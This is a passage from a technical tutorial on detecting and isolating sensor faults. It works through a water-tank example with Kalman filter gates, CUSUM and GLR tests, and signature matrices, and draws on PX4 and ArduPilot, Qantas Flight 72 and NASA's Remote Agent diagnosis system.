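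Each rejection then moves the expected innovation another 0.02 m from zero but widens the gate by only about 0.005 m. After two rejections in a row, the expected innovation is −0.091 m and the gate is at 0.088 m, so the filter will probably reject the next reading too. The error grows in proportion to the number of rejections, while the gate grows roughly with the square root of that number. After 30 rejections, or five minutes, the estimate is about 0.65 m too high and the gate is at 0.18 m, even though the gauge has worked perfectly throughout. The prediction's standard deviation, calculated from P, is only 0.057 m.

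A larger Q makes lock-out less likely. If the engineer doubles the assumed standard deviation of the process noise to 0.02 m per step, the gain rises to 0.62 and the gate to 0.097 m. The same meter error now shifts the innovation by only 0.032 m, and the expected innovation would exceed the gate only after nine rejections in a row instead of two. The drawback is that the filter follows the gauge more closely, including errors of up to 0.097 m.

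### Testing the filter with its own innovations

P can't show that Q, R or the model is wrong, so the evidence has to come from the innovations. When all three are right, the innovations are white, meaning uncorrelated over time. If they were correlated, the filter could have used earlier innovations to make a better prediction. Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, used this to test whether a filter is working optimally. A year later, Mehra and Peschon applied the idea to fault detection, since a fault in the plant can also make the innovations correlated.

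The whiteness test computes the sample correlation between innovations that are j steps apart:

ρ(j) = Σ ν(k) ν(k−j) / Σ ν(k)²

For N white innovations, ρ(j) should lie within ±1.96/√N about 95% of the time. An hour of tank readings gives N = 360 and limits of ±0.10. An observer with L = 0.1 corrects its errors too slowly, so successive residuals tend to have the same sign and ρ(1) is 0.48. At L = 1 the observer overcorrects and ρ(1) is −0.44, which is also the correlation for the two-reading parity relation.

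The table shows what incorrect noise settings do to the tank's filter. The false-alarm rates assume that the filter has accepted all earlier readings.

| Noise settings in the filter | Gain | Three-sigma gate | Actual false-alarm rate | ρ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.39 | 0.077 m | 0.27% | 0 |
| Gauge noise half its true standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.049 m | 6.6% | −0.19 |
| Gauge noise twice its true standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.136 m | almost 0 | 0.21 |
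| Both noises half their true standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.038 m | 13% | 0 |

If R is too small, the filter rejects many good readings, and if R is too large, it accepts offsets of more than 0.10 m. An hour of data will usually reveal either error. The error in the last row is harder to detect. The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so the estimates are as good as before and the innovations are still white, yet the filter rejects one good reading in seven or eight. To find this error, the engineer has to check the innovations' size as well as their whiteness. The average of d² should be 1 for a single measured quantity, and here it is 4.

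A filter that passes all these checks is usually called *consistent*. *Goodness of Fit Tests for Sequential Orbit Determination* takes its criteria from Bar-Shalom and colleagues: innovations must have zero mean, match the filter's computed variance in size, and be white. Teunissen and colleagues show a violation with real equipment, using a filter that estimates timing biases between two satellite-navigation receivers. When the process noise is set to 0.2 instead of 0.5 nanoseconds per square root of a second, the filter's reported error variances no longer match the actual ones.

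Boozer and McDaniel (1972), in *On innovation sequence testing of the Kalman filter*, proved that white innovations don't guarantee an optimal filter, and supported this with simulations. For example, if nothing in the plant carried over from one step to the next (A = 0), earlier corrections would have no effect on the prediction, so the innovations would be white for every gain, although only one gain minimises the error of the updated estimate. A failed whiteness test is therefore stronger evidence that a filter is suboptimal than a passed test is that it is optimal. A failure still doesn't identify the cause, which can be wrong covariances, a wrong model or correlated noise. When the covariances are the cause, Mehra's method can estimate Q and R from the data.

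### Gates in autopilots

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, gates measurements in this way. Its navigation filter, EKF2, is an extended Kalman filter, which replaces a nonlinear model at each step with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The chi-square false-alarm rates therefore hold only approximately. The prediction comes from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose accelerometers and gyroscopes have the same role as the tank's flow meters. Every other measurement has to pass a gate. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives the default widths in standard deviations:

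| Measurement | Default gate | False-alarm rate with correct, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position, satellite velocity, range finder | 5 | 0.00006% |
| Magnetometer, optical flow | 3 | 0.27% |
| Heading | 2.6 | 0.93% |

At five readings per second, the minimum rate PX4 requires of a magnetometer, a three-sigma gate would reject a good reading on each axis about every 74 seconds, so single rejections are routine. PX4 logs a test ratio for each sensor, which is the innovation divided by its limit, and a measurement fails when this ratio exceeds 1. PX4's documentation for version 1.12 also describes an airspeed check that added up such excesses over time before triggering a failsafe.

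The gates never test the IMU, because the filter uses it only for prediction. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, documentation for another open-source autopilot, warns that bad IMU data can therefore produce large innovations for all measurements, as with the tank's faulty flow meter. PX4's documentation says the most common reason for a height estimate to diverge is vibration that corrupts the IMU data. It first recommends a better mount. It also suggests doubling the gate of the main height sensor and raising the assumed accelerometer noise, which corresponds to a larger Q. These changes make the estimate more sensitive to errors in barometric pressure and in the vertical velocity from satellite navigation.

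A gate can also reject a correct measurement because the model is wrong about the surroundings. When a drone follows a rising slope at constant height above the ground, its range finder correctly shows no change, while the accelerometers show a climb. If the range finder is the only active height source, PX4 resets the height estimate to the range finder's reading after 5 seconds of inconsistent data. Otherwise, PX4 declares the range finder faulty and continues with the other sources.

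The operator can choose how PX4 handles prolonged disagreement between satellite navigation and its own estimate. The default mode is designed for a signal that is generally reliable, and resets the position to it after a timeout if no other position source is in use. This ends a lock-out, but if the signal is wrong, the drone adopts a false position, which PX4's documentation calls potentially dangerous. The dead-reckoning mode is designed for a signal that may be lost indefinitely, and avoids resets as long as another source of position or velocity is available. It resists false signals better, but labels a correct signal as faulty if the estimate has drifted too far. Neither mode can detect a position that is wrong from the moment the drone starts, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. For the same reason, a filter can't detect an offset that a tank gauge has had since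 it was installed.

ArduPilot normally resets its position and velocity to the satellite values after about 7 seconds of rejection, according to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*. It also offers an alternative, clipping, in which the filter reduces any innovation beyond the gate to the gate's value and then uses it. In the tank, clipping would limit each correction to 0.39 × 0.077 = 0.03 m. That is more than the 0.02 m error the faulty inlet meter adds per step, so the filter would not lock itself out. But a gauge offset of −0.30 m would pull the estimate down by 0.24 m within eight readings. ArduPilot also notes that clipping makes the filter more susceptible to satellite glitches.

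In addition to its gates, ArduPilot has a failsafe for when the whole filter is unreliable. It computes a score for compass, position and velocity, each from 0 (trustworthy) to 1, and triggers when two of the three stay above a threshold for one second. In flight modes that depend on satellite positions, the drone then lands by default. In one flight logged in ArduPilot's documentation, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite data. The drone switched to landing soon after the position and velocity scores passed the threshold of 0.8. A higher threshold would have let it fly further off course first, but a threshold as low as 0.6 can force a healthy drone to land during aggressive manoeuvres.

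## Bias, drift, stuck-at and spike faults and the tests that catch them

A three-sigma gate rejects a gauge reading that is suddenly 0.30 m too low, but the same error can pass if it builds up slowly. Whether a test catches a fault depends on how the fault develops as well as its size. Engineers commonly distinguish four patterns in faulty sensors: bias (a constant offset), drift (a growing offset), stuck-at (a reading that no longer changes) and spike (a single wild value).

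All four enter the tank's model through the fault term f in the gauge reading. Let n count the readings since the fault began, and leave out noise for now. If the filter accepts every reading, its gain of 0.39 gives

ν(n) = 0.61 ν(n−1) + f(n) − f(n−1)

At each reading, the innovation equals 61% of its previous value plus the latest change in the fault. The effect of a constant fault on the innovation therefore fades, as it did in the Luenberger observer. The sizes below are in units of σ = 0.0256 m, the innovation's standard deviation without a fault, so the three-sigma gate is at 0.077 m.

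### Bias and drift

A bias is a constant offset, f(n) = b. A bias of 0.10 m produces innovations of 0.10, 0.061 and 0.037 m on successive readings, which are 3.9σ, 2.4σ and 1.5σ. Without noise, only the first is outside the gate. With noise, the first has an 18% chance of falling inside, and the second has only a 27% chance of falling outside. After ten readings, the estimate has shifted by almost all of the bias, so the gauge and the model agree again.

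If the gate rejects the first reading, the filter skips the correction, so the innovation stays at 0.10 m while the gate widens. After five rejections the gate has widened to 0.102 m, so the sixth reading passes. The gain is then 0.65, and the estimate jumps by 0.065 m. An operator would see five rejections within a minute and probably nothing after that, although the gauge is still wrong.

A drift grows by the same amount at every step, f(n) = dn. With d = 0.01 m, the first three innovations are 0.4σ, 0.6σ and 0.8σ, and they settle at 0.01/0.39 = 0.0256 m, or 1.0σ. The limit is 1.0σ because d equals the standard deviation of the process noise, which in the tank filter's steady state is the gain times σ. The filter's settings already allow the water level to change by about that much per step, so the filter treats the drift as movement of the water.

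The gate accepts about 98% of these readings. After five minutes the gauge is wrong by 0.30 m and the estimate by about 0.28 m. A sudden error of 0.30 m would have put the reading almost 12σ from the prediction.

### Stuck-at faults and spikes

A stuck gauge repeats its last value, y(k) = y(k₀), even when the water level changes. If the tank is filling by 0.05 m per step, this is the same as a drift of −0.05 m per step. The first stuck reading gives an innovation of −2.0σ and the second gives −3.1σ, which the gate rejects. After that, the innovation grows in magnitude by 0.05 m per step, much faster than the gate widens, so the filter keeps rejecting the readings while the tank fills. If the tank later drains to the level at which the gauge stuck, the readings briefly match the prediction and the filter may accept some of them.

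When inflow and outflow balance, the predicted level stays constant, like the stuck reading, so the innovations shrink towards zero and every reading passes the gate. The remaining sign of the fault is that the noise has disappeared. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010), in *Sensor Faults*, detect this with a rule that flags any series of readings whose standard deviation is zero.

The number of identical readings that should raise suspicion depends on the gauge's resolution. If the tank's gauge displays whole millimetres and the flows balance, a healthy gauge shows the same value twice in a row about once in 75 readings, and four times in a row about once in 330,000. If it displays whole centimetres, it shows the same value four times in a row about once in 350 readings, or 25 times a day. The frozen database copy in the shop example is a software version of the stuck gauge.

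A spike affects a single reading. A 0.5 m spike is 19.5σ from the prediction, so the gate rejects it, and the next reading is normal. Without a gate, the spike would raise the estimate by 0.195 m. The next reading would be correct but 7.6σ below the prediction, and the one after that 4.6σ below. An alarm at this point would flag a correct reading because of the error the spike left in the estimate.

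A gate doesn't always prevent this. After 45 minutes without a reading, the tank's gate has widened to 0.5 m. If the first reading after the gap is a spike of that size, the filter accepts it with a gain of 0.99, and a lock-out of up to 44 minutes follows.

| Fault | Innovation at readings 1, 2, 3 and 10 if the filter accepts everything | What the three-sigma gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.10 m | 3.9σ, 2.4σ, 1.5σ, 0.0σ | Rejects five readings, then accepts the rest |
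| Drift of 0.01 m per step | 0.4σ, 0.6σ, 0.8σ, 1.0σ | Accepts everything |
| Stuck while the tank fills | −2.0σ, −3.1σ, −3.9σ, −5.0σ | Rejects from the second reading |
| Stuck at a constant level | 0σ throughout | Accepts everything |
| Spike of 0.5 m | 19.5σ, −7.6σ, −4.6σ, −0.1σ | Rejects the spike only |

### Why drift needs accumulated evidence

A healthy gauge produces innovations larger than 1σ in about 32% of readings, so a single innovation of 1σ is no evidence of a drift. But a long run of innovations that average 1σ suggests one. The sum of N such innovations is about Nσ, while the standard deviation of the sum is only √N σ, because fault-free innovations are independent. After 9 readings the sum is 3 of these standard deviations from zero, and after 25 readings it is 5.

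If the engineer doesn't know when a drift began, a plain sum also includes noise from the healthy readings before it. After a day of normal operation, the summed noise of 8,640 healthy readings has a standard deviation of 93σ, so a new drift would take minutes to stand out. The test needs a way to discard the noise accumulated before the drift.

### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this by subtracting a small allowance at each step and never letting the sum fall below zero. It uses one sum for upward shifts and another for downward ones. With z(k) as the innovation divided by σ, they are

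C⁺(k) = max[0, C⁺(k−1) + z(k) − 0.5]

C⁻(k) = max[0, C⁻(k−1) − z(k) − 0.5]

The test raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit, here 5. While the gauge is healthy, each sum loses 0.5 per reading on average, so it keeps returning to zero and discards old noise. A shift of 1σ makes one of them gain 0.5 per reading instead.

The allowance, called the reference value, is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides (Bourazas, 2026), states that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all tests with the same rate of false alarms. The reason is that, for a normally distributed z, the logarithm of the ratio of its density with mean 1 to its density with mean 0 is z − 0.5. Each step therefore adds the reading's evidence for a shift of 1σ, and the sum restarts from zero whenever the total evidence favours no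 shift.

JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes the average number of readings until an alarm for a sudden, lasting shift, both for this CUSUM and for a three-sigma limit on single readings:

| Shift in the innovation | Three-sigma gate | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

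The gate's figure for 1σ follows from the 2.28% probability that a reading with that shift exceeds three sigma, which means an alarm takes 1/0.0228, or about 44, readings on average. SigmaXL, another software vendor, gives the same CUSUM values for no shift and for 1σ. At 1σ the CUSUM is four times as fast as the gate, with slightly fewer false alarms. Above about 2.5σ the gate is faster, which is a reason to run both tests on the same innovations.

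The tank's drift takes a few readings to reach its full 1σ, so the CUSUM needs about 13 readings rather than 10, by which time the gauge is wrong by 0.13 m. A slower drift causes a larger error before the alarm. At 0.0025 m per step, the shift is 0.25σ and the alarm comes after about 139 readings, when the gauge is wrong by 0.35 m. With a smaller reference value, the CUSUM would be better suited to such a drift but slower to respond to large shifts.

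A CUSUM also accumulates errors in the model. Suppose the inlet meter reads 2.5% too high at an inflow of 0.020 m³/s, an error the tank's owner may consider acceptable. This error adds 0.0025 m to every prediction and shifts the innovation by −0.25σ, so the test raises an alarm about every 23 minutes although the gauge is fine. The engineer can recalibrate the meter or increase the reference value, which makes the test less sensitive to slow drifts.

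Both sums normally start from zero after a restart, so a fault that is already present has to build up the whole sum before it triggers an alarm. In SigmaXL's calculation, starting at half the limit instead reduces the average delay for a 1σ shift from 10.4 to 6.35 readings, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 readings. This could be useful after a technician has worked on the gauge, provided the filter has an independent estimate of the level to start from.

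### The generalised likelihood ratio test

The CUSUM above tests for a constant shift of known size, but a bias in the tank produces a shift that fades over time, and its size and starting time aren't known in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates both from the data.

It starts from a signature g(n), the innovation that a fault of size 1 produces at its nth reading. The equation at the start of this section gives the signatures: 1, 0.61, 0.37, … for a bias, 1, 1.61, 1.98, … for a drift, and 1, −0.39, −0.24, … for a spike. If a fault of size m began at step θ, the innovations since then are m times the signature plus ordinary noise. The size that makes them most probable is

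m̂ = Σ g ν / Σ g²

where both sums run from step θ to the present. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between this fault and no fault is then

λ(θ) = (Σ g ν)² / (S Σ g²)

with S = σ² = 0.000656 m². The computer calculates λ for every possible starting time within a window, such as the last 30 readings, and takes the largest value. It raises an alarm if that value exceeds a limit, and the corresponding θ and m̂ estimate when the fault began and how large it is.

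Take three innovations of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04 m, or 2.7σ, 2.3σ and 1.6σ. All three pass the gate. If the fault began at the first of them, the test gives:

| Assumed fault | Best-fitting size | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.080 m | 14.9 |
| Drift | 0.033 m per step | 12.3 |
| Spike | 0.031 m | 1.7 |

The squares of the three innovations, in units of σ², add up to 15.4, and λ is the part of this total that a fault's signature can explain. A bias explains nearly all of it, a drift a little less, and a spike almost none. Bias and drift are too close to tell apart from three readings. More readings would distinguish them, because the innovations should fade after a bias and rise to a constant level during a drift.

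For a single starting time chosen in advance, the test statistic for a healthy gauge would reach 14.9 about once in 9,000 tests. But the computer takes the largest of 30 values at every reading, which gives noise many more chances to exceed the limit. The limit therefore has to be higher than the chi-square distribution suggests for one test, and engineers usually set it by simulation. The F-8 flight-control study by Bueno and colleagues used a GLR test of this kind.

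GLR can't recover evidence that the filter has removed. For a bias of size b, the expected signal in λ levels off at 1.59 b²/S, because later innovations contain almost nothing of the fault. The first reading alone contributes b²/S, so for even the best test of the innovations, using later readings helps only as much as a 26% larger bias would. For a bias of 0.05 m, the limit is 6.1. The CUSUM is also limited by this. Without noise, it detects only biases above 0.081 m, compared with 0.077 m for the gate. For a drift of 0.01 m per step, however, λ grows by about 1 with every reading for as long as the drift lasts.

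Detecting small biases therefore requires changing the filter, such as by lowering its gain, and not just the test. A gate in the same filter complicates the calculation because whenever it rejects a reading, the filter skips a correction and the computer has to recalculate the signatures from that step on.

### False alarms against delay

At one reading every ten seconds, a false alarm every 465 readings means about 19 a day. Raising the CUSUM's limit reduces this number quickly. The figures below come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed innovations. The last column shows how long a gate on single readings, widened to match the CUSUM's false-alarm rate, would take to detect the same 1σ shift.

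| CUSUM limit | Average time between false alarms | CUSUM delay for 1σ | Gate delay for 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 minutes | 10 readings | 52 readings |
| 8 | 27 hours | 16 readings | 500 readings |
| 10 | 8 days | 20 readings | 2,400 readings |

Doubling the limit roughly doubles the delay, since a shift of 1σ still adds 0.5 per reading. It also makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, because noise alone would have to push the sum twice as far against a steady pull towards zero. Widening the gate from 3.07σ to 4.34σ reduces false alarms by the same factor, but a shift of 1σ then almost never crosses it.

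In the tank, ten extra readings of drift add 0.10 m to the gauge error. That may be acceptable if the rim is well above the normal level. In an aircraft, the acceptable delay may be less than a second, and the designer then needs a better model or another sensor.

### When faults are rare

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real. Suppose 1 in 1,000 readings is faulty, and a three-sigma gate detects 90% of the faulty readings while rejecting 0.27% of the good ones. In a million readings, there are 1,000 faulty readings and 999,000 good ones:

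- The gate detects 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 faulty readings.
- It also rejects 0.0027 × 999,000 ≈ 2,700 good readings.

Only 900 of the 3,600 alarms, or one in four, are real. If 1 in 10,000 readings is faulty, the share falls to about one in 31. This share depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and how often faults occur. A detector's manufacturer can state the first two, but the third depends on where the sensor is used.

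Better detection hardly helps, because even if the gate caught every faulty reading, only 27% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms is much more effective. With 90% detection, nine in ten alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, which requires a gate of 3.9σ.

Another remedy is to wait for a second rejection in a row before raising an alarm. If rejections of good readings were independent, a second would follow the first only 0.27% of the time. In the tank's filter the figure is closer to 3%, because the filter doesn't correct its prediction after a rejection, so the prediction error that contributed to the first rejection is still there. Waiting would remove about 97% of the false alarms, but it would delay every real alarm by one reading and never raise an alarm for a single spike.

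### How often sensors fail this way

Sharma and colleagues counted three types of fault in four sets of measurements from wireless sensor networks. A SHORT fault is a spike. A CONSTANT fault is a stuck-at fault whose value is far above or below the normal readings. A NOISE fault is an increase in the variance over many readings. It doesn't match any of the tank's four faults.

| Data set | Measurements | Faults found |
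|---|---|---|
| SensorScope | Temperature at 64 weather stations, six months | Spikes in about 0.01% of readings |
| Great Duck Island | Light, humidity and pressure at 15 stations, three months | Mostly spikes, at most about 1 in 2,000 readings, in the light sensors |
| Intel Lab, Berkeley | Temperature at 54 indoor sensors, about five weeks | Noise and constant faults in 20–25% of readings |
| NAMOS | Chlorophyll at nine lake buoys, about one day | Noise and constant faults at four buoys, up to 35% of readings |

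Spikes were rare, and long-lasting faults caused the high percentages. In the Intel data, all the sensors' batteries ran down at about the same time, and most of the faulty readings came from the last days of the deployment. In the lake data, a faulty converter board corrupted long stretches of readings. A figure such as "20% of readings" can therefore come from a single cause that nobody repaired. The rarity calculation depends on whether an engineer counts faulty readings or separate faults.

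Sharma and colleagues couldn't use their method of comparing neighbouring sensors on the Intel data, because it assumes that faults in different sensors are unrelated, and the batteries caused related faults.

Sharma and colleagues say little about bias and drift. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high still shows warm days and cool nights, and they call detecting such calibration errors an open problem when there are no true values and no model of what the sensor should read. Their percentages therefore leave out the two faults that a gate is most likely to miss. They also warn against generalizing from four data sets. All four come from networks of small, mostly battery-powered sensors in the 2000s, so the rates may not apply to an industrial level gauge.

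The SensorScope data illustrate the rarity problem. One method predicted each temperature one step ahead from the same sensor's earlier readings and flagged readings that differed greatly from the prediction. It found about 97% of the spikes and wrongly flagged 0.02% of all readings. But only about 0.01% of readings were spikes, so roughly two in three flagged readings were good. When the same method predicted an hour ahead, it found 77% of the spikes and wrongly flagged 3% of readings, so only about one in 390 flags was a real spike. These ratios are approximate because the researchers had no independent record of the true temperatures and identified the spikes by eye and with a rule about the rate of change.

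In the Intel data, lasting faults became harder to detect after the first day. Comparing readings with predictions made 24 hours ahead caught 90% of the faulty readings on the first day of the faults, but missed about two-thirds of the faulty readings overall. This is because the predictions used faulty readings from the second day on, much as the tank's filter absorbs a bias.

A flagged reading can also be correct. Sharma and colleagues point out that an unexpected event in the environment may look like a fault, and that deleting readings of it can remove the most interesting data. They suggest checking whether the readings match a known type of fault before discarding them.

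### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched down without any command from the pilots. The sudden movements injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a filter that could handle single spikes but not a particular sequence of them.

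The aircraft had three units that each supplied a value for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers can push the nose down automatically. For most quantities the computers used the median of the three units, which a single faulty unit can't move far. The angle of attack was an exception, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and sensor 1 was on the left. In a sideslip, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, limited how fast it could change, and added two checks against the median:

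- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both current values and used the last valid average for 1.2 seconds.
- If any of the three sensors differed too much for more than one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.

These checks handled the usual faults well. A sudden bias triggered the first check immediately and the other after one second. A drift had little effect until it reached the threshold, then triggered the checks in the same way. A single short spike ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed.

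But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers used the current average for one sample without comparing it with the median or limiting its change, so a second spike at that moment went through. The limit on the rate of change then prolonged the error, because it let the false value decline only gradually after the spike ended.

On Flight 72, unit 1 began to send intermittent false values two minutes before the first pitch-down, and it marked its false angles of attack as valid. Many of the spikes occurred because the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another. The ATSB never established what triggered this. A simulation reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft. In that simulation, sensor 1 gave 50.6° and sensor 2 gave 2.3° at the critical moment, an average of about 26°, and two separate protections together moved the elevators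 by 10° to lower the nose. The pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

The second pitch-down required a more complicated sequence of at least four spikes. Their timing is the manufacturer's reconstruction, but the ATSB found that it agreed with the recorded elevator movements and fault messages. Turbulence and the pilots' inputs couldn't explain the movements.

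The one-second rule treated each deviation separately, so it would not reject the unit for shorter spikes, however many there were. A test that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM, could have rejected the unit after several spikes. Whether it would have done so before the first pitch-down depends on its limit and on how many angle-of-attack spikes had occurred by then.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and the false-data fault had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. The filter's weakness dated from the early 1990s. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all failed to reveal it, and the ATSB concluded that the design process hadn't fully accounted for frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

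## Finding the faulty component and carrying on without it

When a single alarm goes off, any of several components could usually be at fault. To isolate the fault, engineers compute several residuals that depend on different components, then compare which residuals raise alarms.

### Residuals that ignore chosen faults

A structured residual is designed to respond to some faults and not others. Nyberg and Frisk give a small example with an actuator signal u and two sensors, where y₁ = 2u and y₂ = 4u + 1. The residual y₁ − 2u doesn't include the second sensor's reading, so a fault in that sensor can't affect it. Similarly, a fault in the first sensor can't affect y₂ − 4u − 1. Eliminating u gives a third residual, 2y₁ − y₂ + 1, which an actuator fault can't affect. Each of the three possible faults therefore affects a different pair of residuals.

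The tank needs more equipment for this. Suppose a pump fills it and a valve drains it, so that the outflow now depends on the level. Three sensors measure level, inflow and outflow, and the computer also knows the pump speed and the valve command. At the valve's present opening, the outflow is 0.010√h m³/s for a level of h metres. Four relations hold when everything works:

- R1, mass balance: the change in level matches the measured inflow minus the measured outflow.
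- R2, outflow law: the measured outflow matches the value calculated from the level and the valve command.
- R3, pump curve: the measured inflow matches the value calculated from the pump speed.
- R4, mass balance without the outflow meter: the change in level matches the measured inflow minus the outflow calculated from the level and the valve command.

A signature matrix lists which faults affect which residuals, with 1 for an effect and 0 for none.

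| Fault | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflow meter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outflow meter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Valve not following its command | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worn pump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With only R1 to R3, a faulty level gauge and a faulty outflow meter give the same pattern. Adding R4 separates them, so all six rows differ. R4 needs no new measurement because its residual at each step is R1's residual minus 5 times R2's. The outflow meter's error cancels in that subtraction.

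For example, suppose the level is steady at 1.00 m and both flows are 0.010 m³/s. The computer evaluates R1 and R4 over ten readings, with a threshold of 0.13 m, or three standard deviations. For R2 and R3 it uses single readings and a threshold of 0.0007 m³/s. If the gauge develops an offset of −0.30 m, R1 and R4 both jump to −0.30 m. The calculated outflow drops to 0.0084 m³/s, so R2 rises to 0.0016 m³/s and also raises an alarm. If the outflow meter instead starts to read 0.004 m³/s too low, R2 is −0.004 m³/s and R1 reaches −0.20 m after ten readings, while R4 stays near zero.

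The gauge's pattern lasts only ten readings. R1 then returns to zero and R4 settles at −0.08 m, inside its threshold, so only R2 still raises an alarm. The computer therefore has to compare the matrix with all the alarms it has stored, not just the current ones. Unlike the mass balance, R2 can also reveal a gauge offset that was there from the start, as long as nobody used the faulty gauge to calibrate the outflow law.

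A small fault can also produce a pattern that matches no row. If the outflow meter reads only 0.002 m³/s too low, R2 raises an alarm, but R1 reaches only −0.10 m and does not. Nyberg and Frisk allow for this with a third entry, X, for a residual that a fault affects only sometimes. If every 1 in the tank's matrix becomes an X, an alarm from a residual rules out the faults with a 0 in its column, but the absence of an alarm rules out nothing. The alarm from R2 then leaves as suspects the gauge, the valve and the outflow meter, which is the faulty one.

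An engineer can find R4 by hand, but a truck engine has far more equations and ways to combine them. *Methods for Automated Design of Fault Detection and Isolation Systems* (Svärd, 2012) presents algorithms that choose a set of residuals to meet a stated isolation requirement. Svärd applied them to a truck's diesel engine and a wind turbine, and reports good performance for the engineering effort involved. Svärd also notes that models of such systems typically fail to describe every operating mode, even after substantial modelling work.

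### Observer banks and simultaneous faults

An observer bank is a set of observers that run in parallel, each without one of the sensors. The tank needs three:

- Observer A leaves out the level gauge. It calculates the level from the two flow meters and corrects it with the outflow law.
- Observer B leaves out the inflow meter and takes the inflow from the pump curve.
- Observer C leaves out the outflow meter and calculates the outflow from the level and the valve command.

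If the gauge fails, B and C raise alarms but A doesn't. The gauge has never influenced A's level estimate, so the controller can use that estimate immediately.

In this scheme, a plant fault can look like a sensor fault. A and C depend on the outflow law and B doesn't, so a valve that doesn't respond to its command triggers A and C, just as a faulty inflow meter would. The pump curve, R3, distinguishes the two faults because it depends on the inflow meter but not on the valve.

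If two sensors are faulty, every observer in the bank still uses at least one of them, so all three observers can raise alarms. The usual remedy is to add observers that each leave out two sensors. A system with ten sensors would need 45 of these, and the eight sensors each one uses must still provide enough redundancy for a residual. The tank has too few sensors for this. Without the gauge and the outflow meter, only the pump curve is left to check.

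Two simultaneous faults also complicate the signature matrix. An outflow-meter fault together with a leak can trigger R1, R2 and R4, the same pattern as a single gauge fault. If both flow meters read 0.004 m³/s too low, their errors cancel in R1, and the alarms from R2, R3 and R4 match a faulty valve plus a worn pump, although the valve and pump both work. Computers usually choose the explanation with the fewest faults, which is reasonable when faults are rare and independent but less reliable when a single cause, such as a failed power supply, can disable several sensors.

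### Diagnosis with logical models

Artificial intelligence researchers developed a similar method, called consistency-based diagnosis, for systems described by logical rules, such as digital circuits. Raymond Reiter published a general theory of it in 1987. The model contains rules for how each component behaves when it works normally, and the computer looks for components whose failure would make the model consistent with the observations.

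The method starts from conflicts. A conflict is a set of components that can't all be working, given what the sensors show. In the tank, an alarm from R1, R2 or R4 each produces one:

- R1: level gauge, inflow meter, outflow meter, watertight tank
- R2: level gauge, outflow meter, valve
- R4: level gauge, inflow meter, valve, watertight tank

A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses, those with no unnecessary component, are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition, called minimal hitting sets. For these three conflicts, the gauge alone is a minimal diagnosis. So are five pairs: the outflow meter and the inflow meter, the outflow meter and the valve, the outflow meter and a leak, the valve and the inflow meter, and the valve and a leak. The same procedure therefore handles two simultaneous faults, although the number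 of candidates can grow quickly in a large system.

Also in 1987, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published a diagnosis program that ranks the candidates by probability. If each component has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the gauge alone is about 1,000 times as likely as any one of the pairs and 200 times as likely as all five pairs combined. The program also recommends the next measurement expected to reduce the uncertainty most. For the tank, this could be a dipstick reading.

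Reiter's basic theory and the 0/1 signature matrix treat a missing alarm differently. If only R1 and R2 raise alarms, the matrix points to the outflow meter, because a faulty gauge should also have triggered R4. Reiter's theory assumes nothing about how a faulty component behaves, so it keeps the gauge as a candidate, since a faulty gauge might satisfy R4 by chance. This avoids wrongly clearing a component but leaves more candidates. Adding models of typical faults makes the diagnosis more specific, as long as the actual fault is among those modeled.

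NASA tried the approach in space in May 1999, when an experimental program called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space One probe for parts of several days. Its diagnosis component, Livingstone, had a model of each device's possible modes, such as a valve being open, closed or stuck. It compared the commands with the sensor data and searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted both. It then used the same model to look for commands that would restore the lost function. Engineers simulated several failures, including a thruster stuck off. Remote Agent identified the stuck thruster and switched to a control mode that didn't need it.

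The engineers had chosen these failures in advance, so they are weak evidence about unexpected ones. During the experiment, Remote Agent also stalled because of a timing error in its own software. Livingstone couldn't identify that fault because its models described only the spacecraft's hardware.

### Operating without the faulty component

The response to a fault depends on which component failed. Nyberg and Frisk describe the goal as keeping the plant available, with reduced performance if necessary, and preventing the fault from developing into a failure. They distinguish passive fault tolerance, in which a single fixed controller handles limited faults, from active fault tolerance, in which the controller changes after an alarm.

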